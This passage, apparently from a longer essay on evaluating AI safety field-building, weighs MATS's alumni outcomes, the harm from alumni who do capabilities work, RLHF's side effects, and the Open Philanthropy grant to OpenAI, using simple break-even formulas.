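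Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, raised a practical problem with choosing fellows by lottery. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. Kidd considers good mentors much scarcer than good fellows and expects powerful AI within a few years, so even one slightly weaker cohort could be a significant loss. This is a serious argument against a full lottery. It is weaker against a small one, in which a mentor who cannot decide between two applicants flips a coin, and it doesn't apply to studying past applicants, since that doesn't affect who gets a place.

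### Speed, stars and private evidence

Kidd also pointed out that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers sooner, rather than to recruit people who would never have entered the field. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, for example, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance without his grant and fellowship, but much more slowly. Researchers could test whether MATS speeds people up by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find a first job.

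If Kidd is right, though, each placement is worth much less than a new career. At the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate, starting a long career six months earlier adds only about a tenth of the career's value. Funders who accept that MATS mainly gets people into the field sooner should not also credit it with their whole careers.

A member of ML4Good's staff objected to comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff. In their rough experience, the top three participants in a cohort of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants would miss those three. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has shown how large these effects are. Hobbhahn, who has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, is a prominent counterexample to the auditor's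 view.

Funders can use a comparison of applicants just above and below the admissions cutoff to help decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. Admitting applicants by lottery would not settle that question quickly either. If one participant in sixty founds an important organisation, a cohort of 120 produces about two founders, which is too few to distinguish the programme's effect from luck.

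The time it takes for results to appear is a weaker objection. Kidd noted that the most valuable results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship, which would delay the findings of a new trial. But MATS has been admitting people since the winter of 2021–22, and for most of its past applicants those eighteen months have already passed.

According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and has probably done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd thinks its staff may judge impact better than outside evaluators who know less about AI safety. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check whether the investigations used a comparison group or how they treated harm. Kidd would like to see a capable independent evaluator but thinks suitable people are hard to hire.

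The funder has seen a related problem among organisations that help people into careers with high social impact. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) notes that applicants to its call for proposals tracked their outcomes in widely differing ways. The team responsible for the call is considering a project on shared standards.

### Side effects that a comparison could detect

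A study of accepted and rejected applicants could measure harms to careers as well as benefits. Researchers could count how many people in each group join capabilities teams, which 1.4% of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey said they had done. Because this outcome is rare, they would need about 600 people in each group to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. They would also have to find out what work people do, since "member of technical staff" at an AI company can mean safety or capabilities work. The same records would show what rejected applicants do instead, and so which other useful work the fellowship draws people away from.

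Some side effects would distort the comparison between accepted and rejected applicants. If an accepted applicant beats a rejected one to the only vacancy at a safety organisation, the programme appears to have created a job, although the field has gained nobody. Rejection can also discourage people. If somebody gives up on AI safety because MATS turned them down, they do worse than if MATS had never existed, which makes the programme look better than it is.

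The design cannot measure changes in reputation or legitimacy. If the presence of MATS alumni makes an AI company look more responsible, the company becomes more attractive to accepted and rejected applicants alike, and to politicians and investors. Subtracting one group's outcomes from the other's removes any effect that reaches both equally. To measure these changes, evaluators would have to compare companies, or the same company before and after it hired the alumni, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

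## Alumni who go on to make AI more capable

Programmes like MATS and ARENA teach people to train, probe and test AI systems. AI companies also need these skills for capabilities work, and some alumni take jobs doing it. How much this counts against a grant depends on how many alumni take such jobs, how many would have done so without the programme, and how much harm each one does compared with the good a safety researcher does.

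### How many alumni do capabilities work

In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities. About 35 had jobs or internships in AI safety, and another 21 did alignment research independently. Even without the independent researchers, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers was about 35 to 1. By March 2026, MATS's longer-running data on alumni careers showed a ratio of only 8 to 1.

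Both figures could be right, because one in 72 is a very small count. If 5% of all alumni had gone into capabilities work, a random sample of 72 would still include at most one of them about one time in eight.

The sample wasn't random either, since more than half of the alumni did not reply. Alumni who train larger models may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire from a safety programme. Suppose half of the roughly 85 people who did not reply had safety jobs, a similar share to those who did reply. If eight or nine of the 85, about one in ten, were capabilities researchers, the overall ratio would fall to 8 to 1.

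The figures also depend on who is counted as working on capabilities. MATS listed three alumni who had chosen the capabilities label, two of whom had replied too late to be in the statistics. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text). Another described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at the same company. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work. Adding the two late replies raises the share from 1.4% to 4% and lowers the ratio from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Excluding the person working on start-ups raises the ratio again.

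The 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle how many alumni work on making AI more capable, because MATS classified them by type of employer instead of by what they did there. Added up across cohorts, its breakdown puts 101 of 106 alumni at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 must be in both categories. An alumnus at Anthropic could presumably count as working for a safety organisation while working full-time on pretraining.

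Other counts only put an upper limit on the number of alumni who work in capabilities. MATS found that, of the fellows who stayed on for an extension after one of its 2024 programmes, 61% worked full time on AI safety within five months and 22% did some safety-related work. If the remaining 17% had all gone into capabilities, the ratio of full-time safety workers to capabilities workers would be 3.6 to 1, but some had surely gone back to university or to unrelated jobs. In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety or security. Combined with the 8-to-1 ratio, this suggests that of every 100 alumni, about 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 in something else. At that rate, a cohort of 120 would produce 12 capabilities researchers.

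### How many capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher

The break-even ratio is the number of additional capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the good done by one additional safety researcher. In 2023, MATS estimated this ratio at 5 to 10, comparing a typical fellow who goes into safety with typical capabilities researchers. In March 2026, a member of its team wrote that the ratio was probably closer to 100, though 10 was not a crazy estimate. Neither gave a calculation to support the estimate.

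One of the two reasons MATS gave in 2023 was that most capabilities researchers worked on things with little bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation. That may be true of the typical capabilities researcher but is much less true of MATS alumni. Of the three alumni MATS listed, two had gone to work on pretraining at one of the leading companies, so a fair break-even ratio for MATS alumni would be lower.

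The other reason was that safety has more easy problems left to solve, because fewer people have worked on it. Supporters of field-building sometimes illustrate this with headcounts. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But it isn't clear that a better ratio is the right goal. If nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, a fairly small number of capabilities researchers could build it before a much larger number of safety researchers found out how.

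A better way to compare the two is to ask how much time a capabilities researcher takes away from everyone else. Let e be the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when the capabilities workforce grows by 1%. One extra person in a workforce of 25,000 then speeds up progress by a fraction e/25,000. If e is 1, that person brings dangerous AI about 21 minutes closer in a year of work. Everybody in the safety field loses those 21 minutes. With 2,500 people in the field, the loss adds up to a tenth of a researcher-year, while an extra safety researcher supplies a whole one. So

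break-even ratio = capabilities workforce ÷ (e × safety workforce),

which is 10 in this example. The figure of 25,000 is made up, and the right value of e is disputed. If progress depends mostly on computing power and e is only 0.1, the break-even ratio is 100. MATS's two estimates may therefore differ only in how much they assume that one more researcher speeds things up. AI companies now have so much money and so many applicants that a low e seems plausible for an ordinary recruit.

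Under this formula, if field-builders double the number of safety researchers, the break-even ratio halves, because each lost day then means a lost day of work for twice as many people. The formula values time only for the research done in it. Governments also need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, so people who expect safety to come mainly from politics should use a lower break-even ratio.

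### What a six-week delay is worth

Forecasters have published few estimates of how much any single decision speeds up or slows down dangerous AI. A recent one concerns Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company would postpone training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The postponement will last at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher.

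A leading company is holding back its next big training run for 42 days, which delays AI by about 6% of that time, or two and a half days. This makes it hard to believe that one ordinary recruit to a pretraining team matters enormously. Even if one alumnus sped up AI by two and a half days, a safety field of 2,500 people would lose about 17 researcher-years. That is a serious loss, but four safety researchers working for five years would more than make up for it.

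However, dividing the two to three days by the number of people at Anthropic would not give one person's contribution. Anthropic's staff keep doing research during the delay, so the estimate measures the value of a training run's timing, not the value of the staff. A good researcher can find a method that makes every later training run cheaper, and other companies may copy it. The estimate is also a median, and an unusually influential person could matter far more than it suggests.

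Other results from the same modelling suggest that research matters more than the timing of one run. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if it kept this up while AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days across the industry would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. An alumnus who makes AI systems better at AI research could therefore do more harm than one who helps run a bigger training job.

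### Adding up the good and the harm

Let S be the number of alumni who work in safety and C the number who work in capabilities. The programme caused a fraction qS of the safety careers and a fraction qC of the capabilities careers. If v is the good done by one safety hire and h the harm done by one capabilities hire, then

net value = S·qS·v − C·qC·h.

The result turns negative when h/v is greater than (S·qS)/(C·qC). With 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, if the programme caused the same fraction of careers in each group, this happens when one capabilities hire does more than 8 times as much harm as one safety hire does good. If the programme caused a quarter of the safety careers but half of the capabilities careers, it added 20 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, and the threshold falls to 4.

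The threshold can fall further if, as Kidd stresses, MATS mainly speeds people up. If a six-month head start adds about a tenth of a career's value, speeding up 80 careers is worth only as much as adding 8 new ones. If half of the ten capabilities careers are entirely new, the threshold is 8/5, or 1.6.

| Ratio of safety to capabilities alumni | Assumed effect of the programme | Net value is negative if one capabilities hire does more harm than |
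|---|---|---|
| 35 to 1 | Same fraction of both groups | 35 safety hires do good |
| 8 to 1 | Same fraction of both groups | 8 safety hires do good |
| 8 to 1 | Caused 25% of safety careers and 50% of capabilities careers | 4 safety hires do good |
| 3.6 to 1 | Same fraction of both groups | 3.6 safety hires do good |
| 8 to 1 | Safety careers start six months sooner; caused 50% of capabilities careers | 1.6 safety hires do good |

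A break-even ratio of 5 means that one capabilities hire does a fifth as much harm as one safety hire does good. Even that fifth, the least favourable of MATS's estimates, is well below every threshold in the table, and is one eighth of the threshold in the last row. With 20 people added to safety and 5 to capabilities, the harm would cancel 5% of the good at a ratio of 5, and 0.25% at a ratio of 100.

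So if MATS's assumptions about the typical alumnus in each group are anywhere near right, alumni who do capabilities work do little harm compared with the good done by those who work on safety. The harm would outweigh the good only if a few people did vastly more harm than a typical capabilities researcher, or if safety hires did much less good than MATS thinks.

### MATS's defence of its selection

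In 2023, critics argued that programmes like MATS were bringing people into machine learning who would otherwise have stayed out. MATS replied that its typical fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only a tenth of fellows were undergraduates. It believed that most would have worked in AI anyway, which would make qC small in the formula.

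This is a good answer to the charge that MATS turns outsiders into AI researchers, but a weaker one to the charge that it makes existing AI researchers more dangerous. A doctoral student who would have spent a career on medical imaging also counts as already working in AI. If three months in Berkeley lead that student to a pretraining team, the fellowship has caused the kind of capabilities career that matters most. The fellowship may also help somebody who would have joined the team anyway to do the job better or start it sooner.

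MATS also tries to attract people who care about catastrophic risks. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in safety groups' chat channels, and on job boards and forums that people interested in AI risk already read. Applicants had to answer demanding questions about AI safety and know about as much as someone who had taken an introductory course. These barriers were partly deliberate, since they put off people who just wanted a prestigious place to learn machine learning.

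As MATS has grown, it has looked for applicants more widely. In 2023 it began using Twitter and a popular science presenter's YouTube and TikTok channels, and at first it did not see a large increase in weaker applicants. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, advertise the fellowship to people who build AI. These people probably include some very capable safety researchers, but they also have more ways to do harm than the readers of a safety forum.

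MATS's admissions process in 2026 relied heavily on ability. For research based on experiments, it scored applicants with weights of 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Half of the technical score was for machine learning engineering. Motivation had no weight of its own, although applicants described theirs at the first stage and mentors made the final choice. A score like this seems a sensible way to find people who can do good research, but it doesn't distinguish well between people who will use those skills for safety and people who won't.

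MATS's other filter is low pay. Its stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, which was above academic pay but well below what a typical fellow could have earned as an intern in industry. For 2027 it is offering $19,200 for twelve weeks, or nearly $7,000 a month. Either sum should discourage people who only want money. But fellows make the more important choice after the programme ends, when an AI company may offer them several times as much, and a modest stipend a few months earlier does little to change that choice.

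MATS wrote in 2023 that a cohort was very unlikely to produce one to five typical capabilities researchers, and that even if it did, the harm they caused would be much smaller than the benefit from the other fellows. About 157 people had gone through its first four programmes, or about 39 in each. If about 80% of them went into safety, and the later 8-to-1 ratio of safety to capabilities alumni applied to them, each cohort produced about four capabilities researchers. MATS was therefore probably too optimistic about where its alumni would go. Its conclusion still holds, because by its own estimate the harm from four capabilities researchers is smaller than the benefit from one safety researcher.

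Cutting the funding for safety work could also produce more capabilities researchers. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers argued in 2023 that some people were applying to Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job close to safety and could find nothing better. A grant could keep such people out of capabilities work. Another of the fund's managers largely agreed, but expected that grants to less experienced people, who could not yet get such a job, would be more likely to help capabilities. Kidd reports that MATS accepts only about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers. If these people give up on safety, some will presumably work for AI companies, and they won't be included in counts of MATS alumni.

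### When safety research speeds up AI

So far, we have counted everyone on a safety team as doing good, but safety research can also make AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers ask people to compare pairs of answers from a language model, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others developed the method to get AI systems to do what people want. It also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made ChatGPT possible.

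Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that all safety work is capabilities work. If capabilities research is an aircraft's engine and safety research is its steering, as people often say, then better steering also leads to a faster engine, because passengers who trust the plane to land where they want to go get on board and pay for one. The only exception Kidd could imagine was safety research done by a completely loyal team with enormous resources that kept everything secret until the end.

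Kidd is "50-50" on whether RLHF sped up AI unnecessarily. The idea was already circulating, and Kidd thinks somebody else would have developed it before long. Without it, ChatGPT might have come a year or two later, but Kidd doubts that safety researchers would have achieved much in that time because there were so few of them. If there were 300, an extra year would have given them 300 researcher-years, which today's field of 2,500 could do in about six weeks. ChatGPT also drew many people into AI safety, and more capable models made new kinds of safety research possible. For example, researchers could not usefully study debates between AI systems until the systems were good enough to debate.

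This argument is reasonable, but it counts only the research that the existing field would have done. Governments, universities and funders would have had the extra time too, though they might not have used it, since many of them took notice only because of ChatGPT. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, attributes at least part of the later rush of money and people into AI to the change from text predictors to assistants. If a delay would have slowed that rush, it might have been worth much more than 300 researcher-years. Kidd would like to rerun history without RLHF to see what would happen. Without such a test, the question probably has no firm answer.

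The Long-Term Future Fund manager who worried about people applying to Anthropic also argued that when people from the safety community had advanced AI, most of them had been trying to. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, was not a by-product of alignment research. RLHF may be an exception. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that happens to help with it. On that guess, every safety hire also does a tenth of the harm of a capabilities hire. With eight safety hires for each capabilities hire and equal causal fractions, the threshold falls from 8 to about 4.4. Because there are so many more safety researchers, their side effects would together do nearly as much harm as the work of alumni who openly work on capabilities.

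Some critics go further and doubt that most safety research helps at all. They distinguish between methods that keep today's models well behaved and methods that would still work on systems much smarter than people. The first kind makes models reliable enough to sell and to trust with more important tasks. If companies always deploy AI slightly beyond what their safety methods can handle, better methods lead them to deploy more powerful systems, and the margin of safety never grows. A researcher who makes current models more reliable would then bring dangerous systems closer without making them safer.

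On this view, a large part of S should count as harm. Suppose 60% of safety hires do work that helps only with current systems, and each of them does two-thirds as much harm as each of the other hires does good. The harm then cancels out the good, even before counting any capabilities researchers. Few people in the field hold the most extreme version of this view, but even a mild version matters more than whether the ratio is 35 to 1 or 8 to 1.

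However, methods for current systems may lead researchers to methods for later ones. Kidd notes that many people in AI safety now hope to have moderately capable AI systems do much of the alignment research on their successors, and that RLHF opened up promising ways to build such systems. If this plan works, making current models reliable is one of the most useful things anyone can do. But if those systems are too dangerous by the time they are capable enough to help, or if their research looks sound but isn't, the same work will have shortened the time available to solve alignment. A funder cannot find out whether the plan will work by counting alumni careers. MATS spreads its fellows across many research directions, which limits the damage if one turns out to be harmful, but this helps much less if the whole approach is wrong.

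### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A few people can also do much more harm than the typical capabilities researcher, especially if they start a company. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In April 2025, three former Epoch staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI companies could use to teach their models ordinary jobs. According to Fortune, the company's stated aim was to automate the entire economy, and the company described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year.

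Many people who had seen Epoch as part of the AI safety community were furious. Critics said that donors had paid for research on AI trends to make AI safer, and that the founders were now using what they had learned to speed up AI development, which some called a betrayal. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 gift for general support in January 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor.

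Defenders replied that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organisation. One of its founders had openly said that its culture was not especially concerned about most AI risks, and Barnett had publicly argued for views that many safety researchers reject. They added that people who leave an organisation are free to start another. The defenders seem right about the founders' obligations, but their argument is uncomfortable for the donors, who could have learned the staff's views by reading what they had written or asking them.

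It is less clear that the grants caused the harm. The founders were three able researchers who favoured rapid automation, and they might have started a similar company without working at Epoch. Mechanize also reportedly sells mainly coding exercises for training models, and AI companies can make these themselves or buy them elsewhere. But Epoch gave the founders a place to work together, a reputation, and experience in measuring what AI cannot yet do. Critics have made a related complaint about Epoch's own tests, such as its collection of hard mathematics problems, because AI companies can train towards any good test. That would be a capabilities externality even if no one had left Epoch.

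Epoch is a research group, but alumni of training fellowships can start companies too. If 75% of MATS's 631 alumni work in safety and MATS caused a quarter of those careers, it has added about 118 safety researchers. Over five years they would do about 590 researcher-years of work, which a field of 2,500 people would do in about twelve weeks. To cancel out that work, one alumnus's company would have to bring dangerous AI about twelve weeks closer, roughly thirty times the effect Lifland expects from Anthropic's six-week delay. A supplier of training exercises probably would not have that large an effect, but a company that trained frontier models and set off a race with its competitors might.

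## Whether field-building helped create and legitimise AI companies

People worried about the dangers of AI also helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all far larger than Mechanize. The safety community supplied some of the introductions, motives and early money. Field-building may also help AI companies today. A respected safety team can make a company more attractive to recruits, customers and regulators, and a programme that counts a job at an AI company as a success makes such jobs more prestigious.

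DeepMind's founding matters to funders mainly as evidence of what similar grants might do, since new grants cannot change it. The effects on reputation and prestige are continuing, however, and could grow with every cohort of fellows.

### Introductions, motives and early money

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, also donated to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel met DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis at one of the institute's events. Keach Hagey (2025), writing in WIRED, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect the company with Thiel. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, had spent months reading and commenting on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky set out the case for worrying about AI. Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Funders often pay for conferences so that talented people can meet experts and donors, as Hassabis met Thiel.

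The community contributed to OpenAI mainly by supplying a motive for founding it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had helped persuade Elon Musk that AI would be enormously important. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that Hassabis could not be trusted with it, Musk joined them in founding OpenAI. Hagey also traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress, so helping DeepMind may have led to OpenAI. Some safety advocates were pleased at the time. In a 2017 book, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had raised $10 million from Musk for a safety nonprofit, described OpenAI's creation as a hopeful sign.

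Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy on AI while working at OpenAI. One critic wishes the community had coordinated to stop yet another developer from starting up, but accepts that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and left the community with less money and less influence over the company.

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists warning about AI inspired OpenAI and its rivals by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. Landau-Taylor adds that these activists are now persuading Western governments of the same thing, which could speed up AI development again.

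Even so, somebody would probably have built similar companies eventually. AI was always going to be valuable, and several firms usually compete to develop a valuable technology. Founders who could not appeal to Musk's fear of AI would have looked for another pitch. If so, the community mainly affected when the companies appeared and who ran them.

Some defenders also point out that DeepMind was founded in 2010, before effective altruism existed as a movement. This is a reasonable objection to blaming effective altruists for DeepMind, but it matters less to a funder who wants to know what can happen when a nonprofit introduces ambitious AI researchers to rich investors.

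### The dispute over credit and blame

In 2026, a reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that the three companies were, loosely speaking, results of field-building. The reader was unsure whether the companies should count, but thought that if they did, field-building had probably been strongly net negative so far.

Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. Habryka argued that evaluators who trace the companies back to field-building should trace the benefits back just as far. The community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to its ideas when they try to work out what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from faster progress.

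Bergal largely agreed, and doubted that the companies had sped up AI enough to deprive the world of much useful time. Bergal's intuition is that without the movement, people would be facing the same risks but know less about them.

The demand for symmetry is fair, but it doesn't show that the benefits are larger than the harms. If the companies did harm A and the warnings did good W, symmetry means counting both, and the net effect, W − A, can still be negative. Bergal's conclusion also depends on the claim that a world with more time and no movement would have prepared less.

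A rough calculation shows what that claim requires. Let T be the number of years left before dangerous AI arrives, d the number of years by which the community brought it closer, and f the fraction of today's safety field that would exist if the community never had. With N people, the field can do NT researcher-years of work in the time left. Without the community, the field would have more time but fewer people, and could do fN(T + d). The community comes out ahead if

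f < T/(T + d).

In a 2023 discussion, one commenter guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though they noted that most people they had talked to believed it was less. Suppose that powerful AI arrives after four years of safety work. If it arrived six months early, the effective altruism community still increased the total safety work done beforehand, provided that the work would have gone at less than 89% of its actual pace without the community. If it arrived three years early, the threshold is 57%. The pace could well have been below both thresholds, since this community built most of the safety field's funders and training programmes.

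This supports Bergal, but only narrowly. With f at 50% and d at three years, the smaller field would do 3.5N researcher-years of work instead of 4N. It would have to grow by only about 15% to catch up, and it would have three extra years to do so. The calculation also leaves out anything governments might have done with the extra time.

Grantmakers in this community have been less confident than Bergal. In 2023, a Long-Term Future Fund manager thought it very likely that the community had caused some of the worst capabilities externalities of the past decade, citing the founding of DeepMind as an example. The manager saw a strong case both for and against the view that people who thought like them had done more good than harm. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* would prefer a world without any of the three companies, but was also quite uncertain.

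Bergal also argues that so much money and talent now goes into AI for commercial reasons that further field-building can do little to speed it up. This is convincing for a student group or a bootcamp, but less so for a grant that helps unusually able people start a company or introduces them to a new kind of investor.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy also announced a direct grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and most of its work was aimed at advancing AI.

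Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations with top researchers that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading AI developer would make safety research more legitimate and give safety researchers better career options. Critics later worried that safety research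 had instead made the developer more legitimate.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant in response. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

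The main risk Open Philanthropy described was a disagreement with OpenAI about strategy. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement but would not be surprised by one later. The main text does not mention that the money could speed up AI, or that the grant could make OpenAI look more responsible than it was. Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to be good for the world even without the partnership. It planned a fuller review after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk.

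### What people have made of the grant since

Karnofsky defended the grant to OpenAI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he argued that OpenAI had set useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He also thought that critics should judge the grant separately from the company, since much of the purpose of the grant was to let the funder take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

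Dustin Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". This must be right, because OpenAI started in 2015, before the grant. He thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He even hopes that the grant slowed AI down, but adds that outsiders can rarely tell what one board member changed.

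Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its costs, so its total spending was around $32 million. The grant would have covered almost a third of that.

Whether this sped up OpenAI's research depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. One critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. Thirty draws would give a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could already afford a thousand draws, thirty more would make almost no difference. Moskovitz pointed out that the original funders had offered up to $1 billion in grants. On that view, the extra money made little difference, although an offer of "up to" $1 billion is less useful than money already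 received.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may have mattered more as an endorsement than as funding. One supporter thought it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant, and that its main possible downside was encouraging effective altruists to work at OpenAI. The supporter thought their labour was worth much more than $30 million, and that its effect was probably good because some of them did safety work and gained influence. The supporter would gladly accept 0.001% faster AI progress in return for an OpenAI that was 5% more focused on alignment, but thought the true speed-up was much larger. A sceptic replied that even a 0.1% speed-up might be too much, though neither of them had a way to measure these percentages.

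Opinions of the grant became harsher after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but failed to keep him out. Karnofsky had already left the board because Daniela Amodei's role in launching Anthropic created a potential conflict of interest. Critics concluded that the board seat had achieved little and that the grant had helped OpenAI present itself as safe. A defender replied that the outcome did not prove the seat had been a bad bet, since prediction markets had shown a real chance that Altman's removal would last. Others blamed Open Philanthropy's allies for not keeping enough board seats.

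Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. This shows that the funder, its advisers and two of the leading AI companies drew their people from a small circle, though it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the grant in bad faith.

### Safety teams and a company's reputation

Safety-washing means making dangerous AI development look responsible by associating it with safety work. A company can mention its safety researchers when it recruits, sells its products or lobbies against a law, even if those researchers have little say over what it builds. A commenter on Bergal's essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* complained that people take promising safety ideas and change their meaning to attract talent or investment, or to fend off political attacks.

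In 2023, a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have donated $300,000 to $400,000 if they had not worried that AI safety was a front for advancing AI. One of the fund's managers replied that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would do more good than harm.

The manager thought, with weak to moderate confidence, that safety work at large AI companies was a good or even great idea. An important disagreement was over how much of it ended up as safety-washing. The manager mostly opposed taking other jobs there. People often justify such jobs by the experience they provide, but the manager thought an ordinary machine learning job, such as working on advertising at Google, would be nearly as useful without the same harm. The manager also feared that a company's culture and incentives would gradually change its employees' beliefs, and had no good solution to this.

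Another of the fund's managers, who had turned down a job at Anthropic, argued that a shortage of independent funding may push people into these companies. The manager thought that a good fraction of the people the fund could not afford to support would have been much less likely to join a company if they had received a grant. The fund could test this with its own records by comparing people who got grants in early 2023 with similar people it rejected later that year, when its bar was higher. It would have to account for AI companies also hiring more people by then.

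For a programme that sends most of its alumni to companies, even a moderate harm to each company's critics or regulators could matter. MATS's 2025 breakdown put 86 of 106 alumni at frontier labs. Suppose all 106 do safety work worth v each, and each of the 86 also does harm r by making a company look more responsible. The net value is

106v − 86r,

which turns negative when r is more than about 1.2 times v. The equivalent threshold for capabilities careers, at a ratio of 8 to 1, was 8 times v. The legitimacy effect can therefore be much smaller per person and still reverse the verdict, because it applies to so many more people.

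A typical recruit probably doesn't add much to an AI company's legitimacy. A company's first few well-known safety researchers do much more for its reputation than its hundredth, and if one candidate turns the job down, the company can usually hire another. But a famous researcher, or an outside programme that publicly praises a company, could have a much larger effect than an ordinary alumnus.

Some evaluations leave this effect out. The Center for AI Safety's models omit diffuse effects, and Arb Research assumed that AI Safety Camp had no negative effects on the field. The appendix on possible harms in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* doesn't mention it either.

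Researchers could measure part of the legitimacy effect without comparing the few companies that exist. They could show job candidates, business customers or legislative staff a description of an AI company, and randomly vary whether it mentions a large safety team with graduates of well-known fellowships. If readers of that version were more willing to work for the company or less willing to regulate it, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect. Researchers would still need to know whether the safety team deserved the trust, since trust in a company that really is safer is a benefit.

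Safety-minded staff can also influence a company from inside. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their careers. Such a statement may push the companies to be more careful, but it may equally make them look responsible while they carry on much as before.

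### When a job at an AI company counts as success

Field-builders also influence which careers ambitious newcomers admire. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal cites people doing valuable work as evidence that field-building succeeds. The examples include Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

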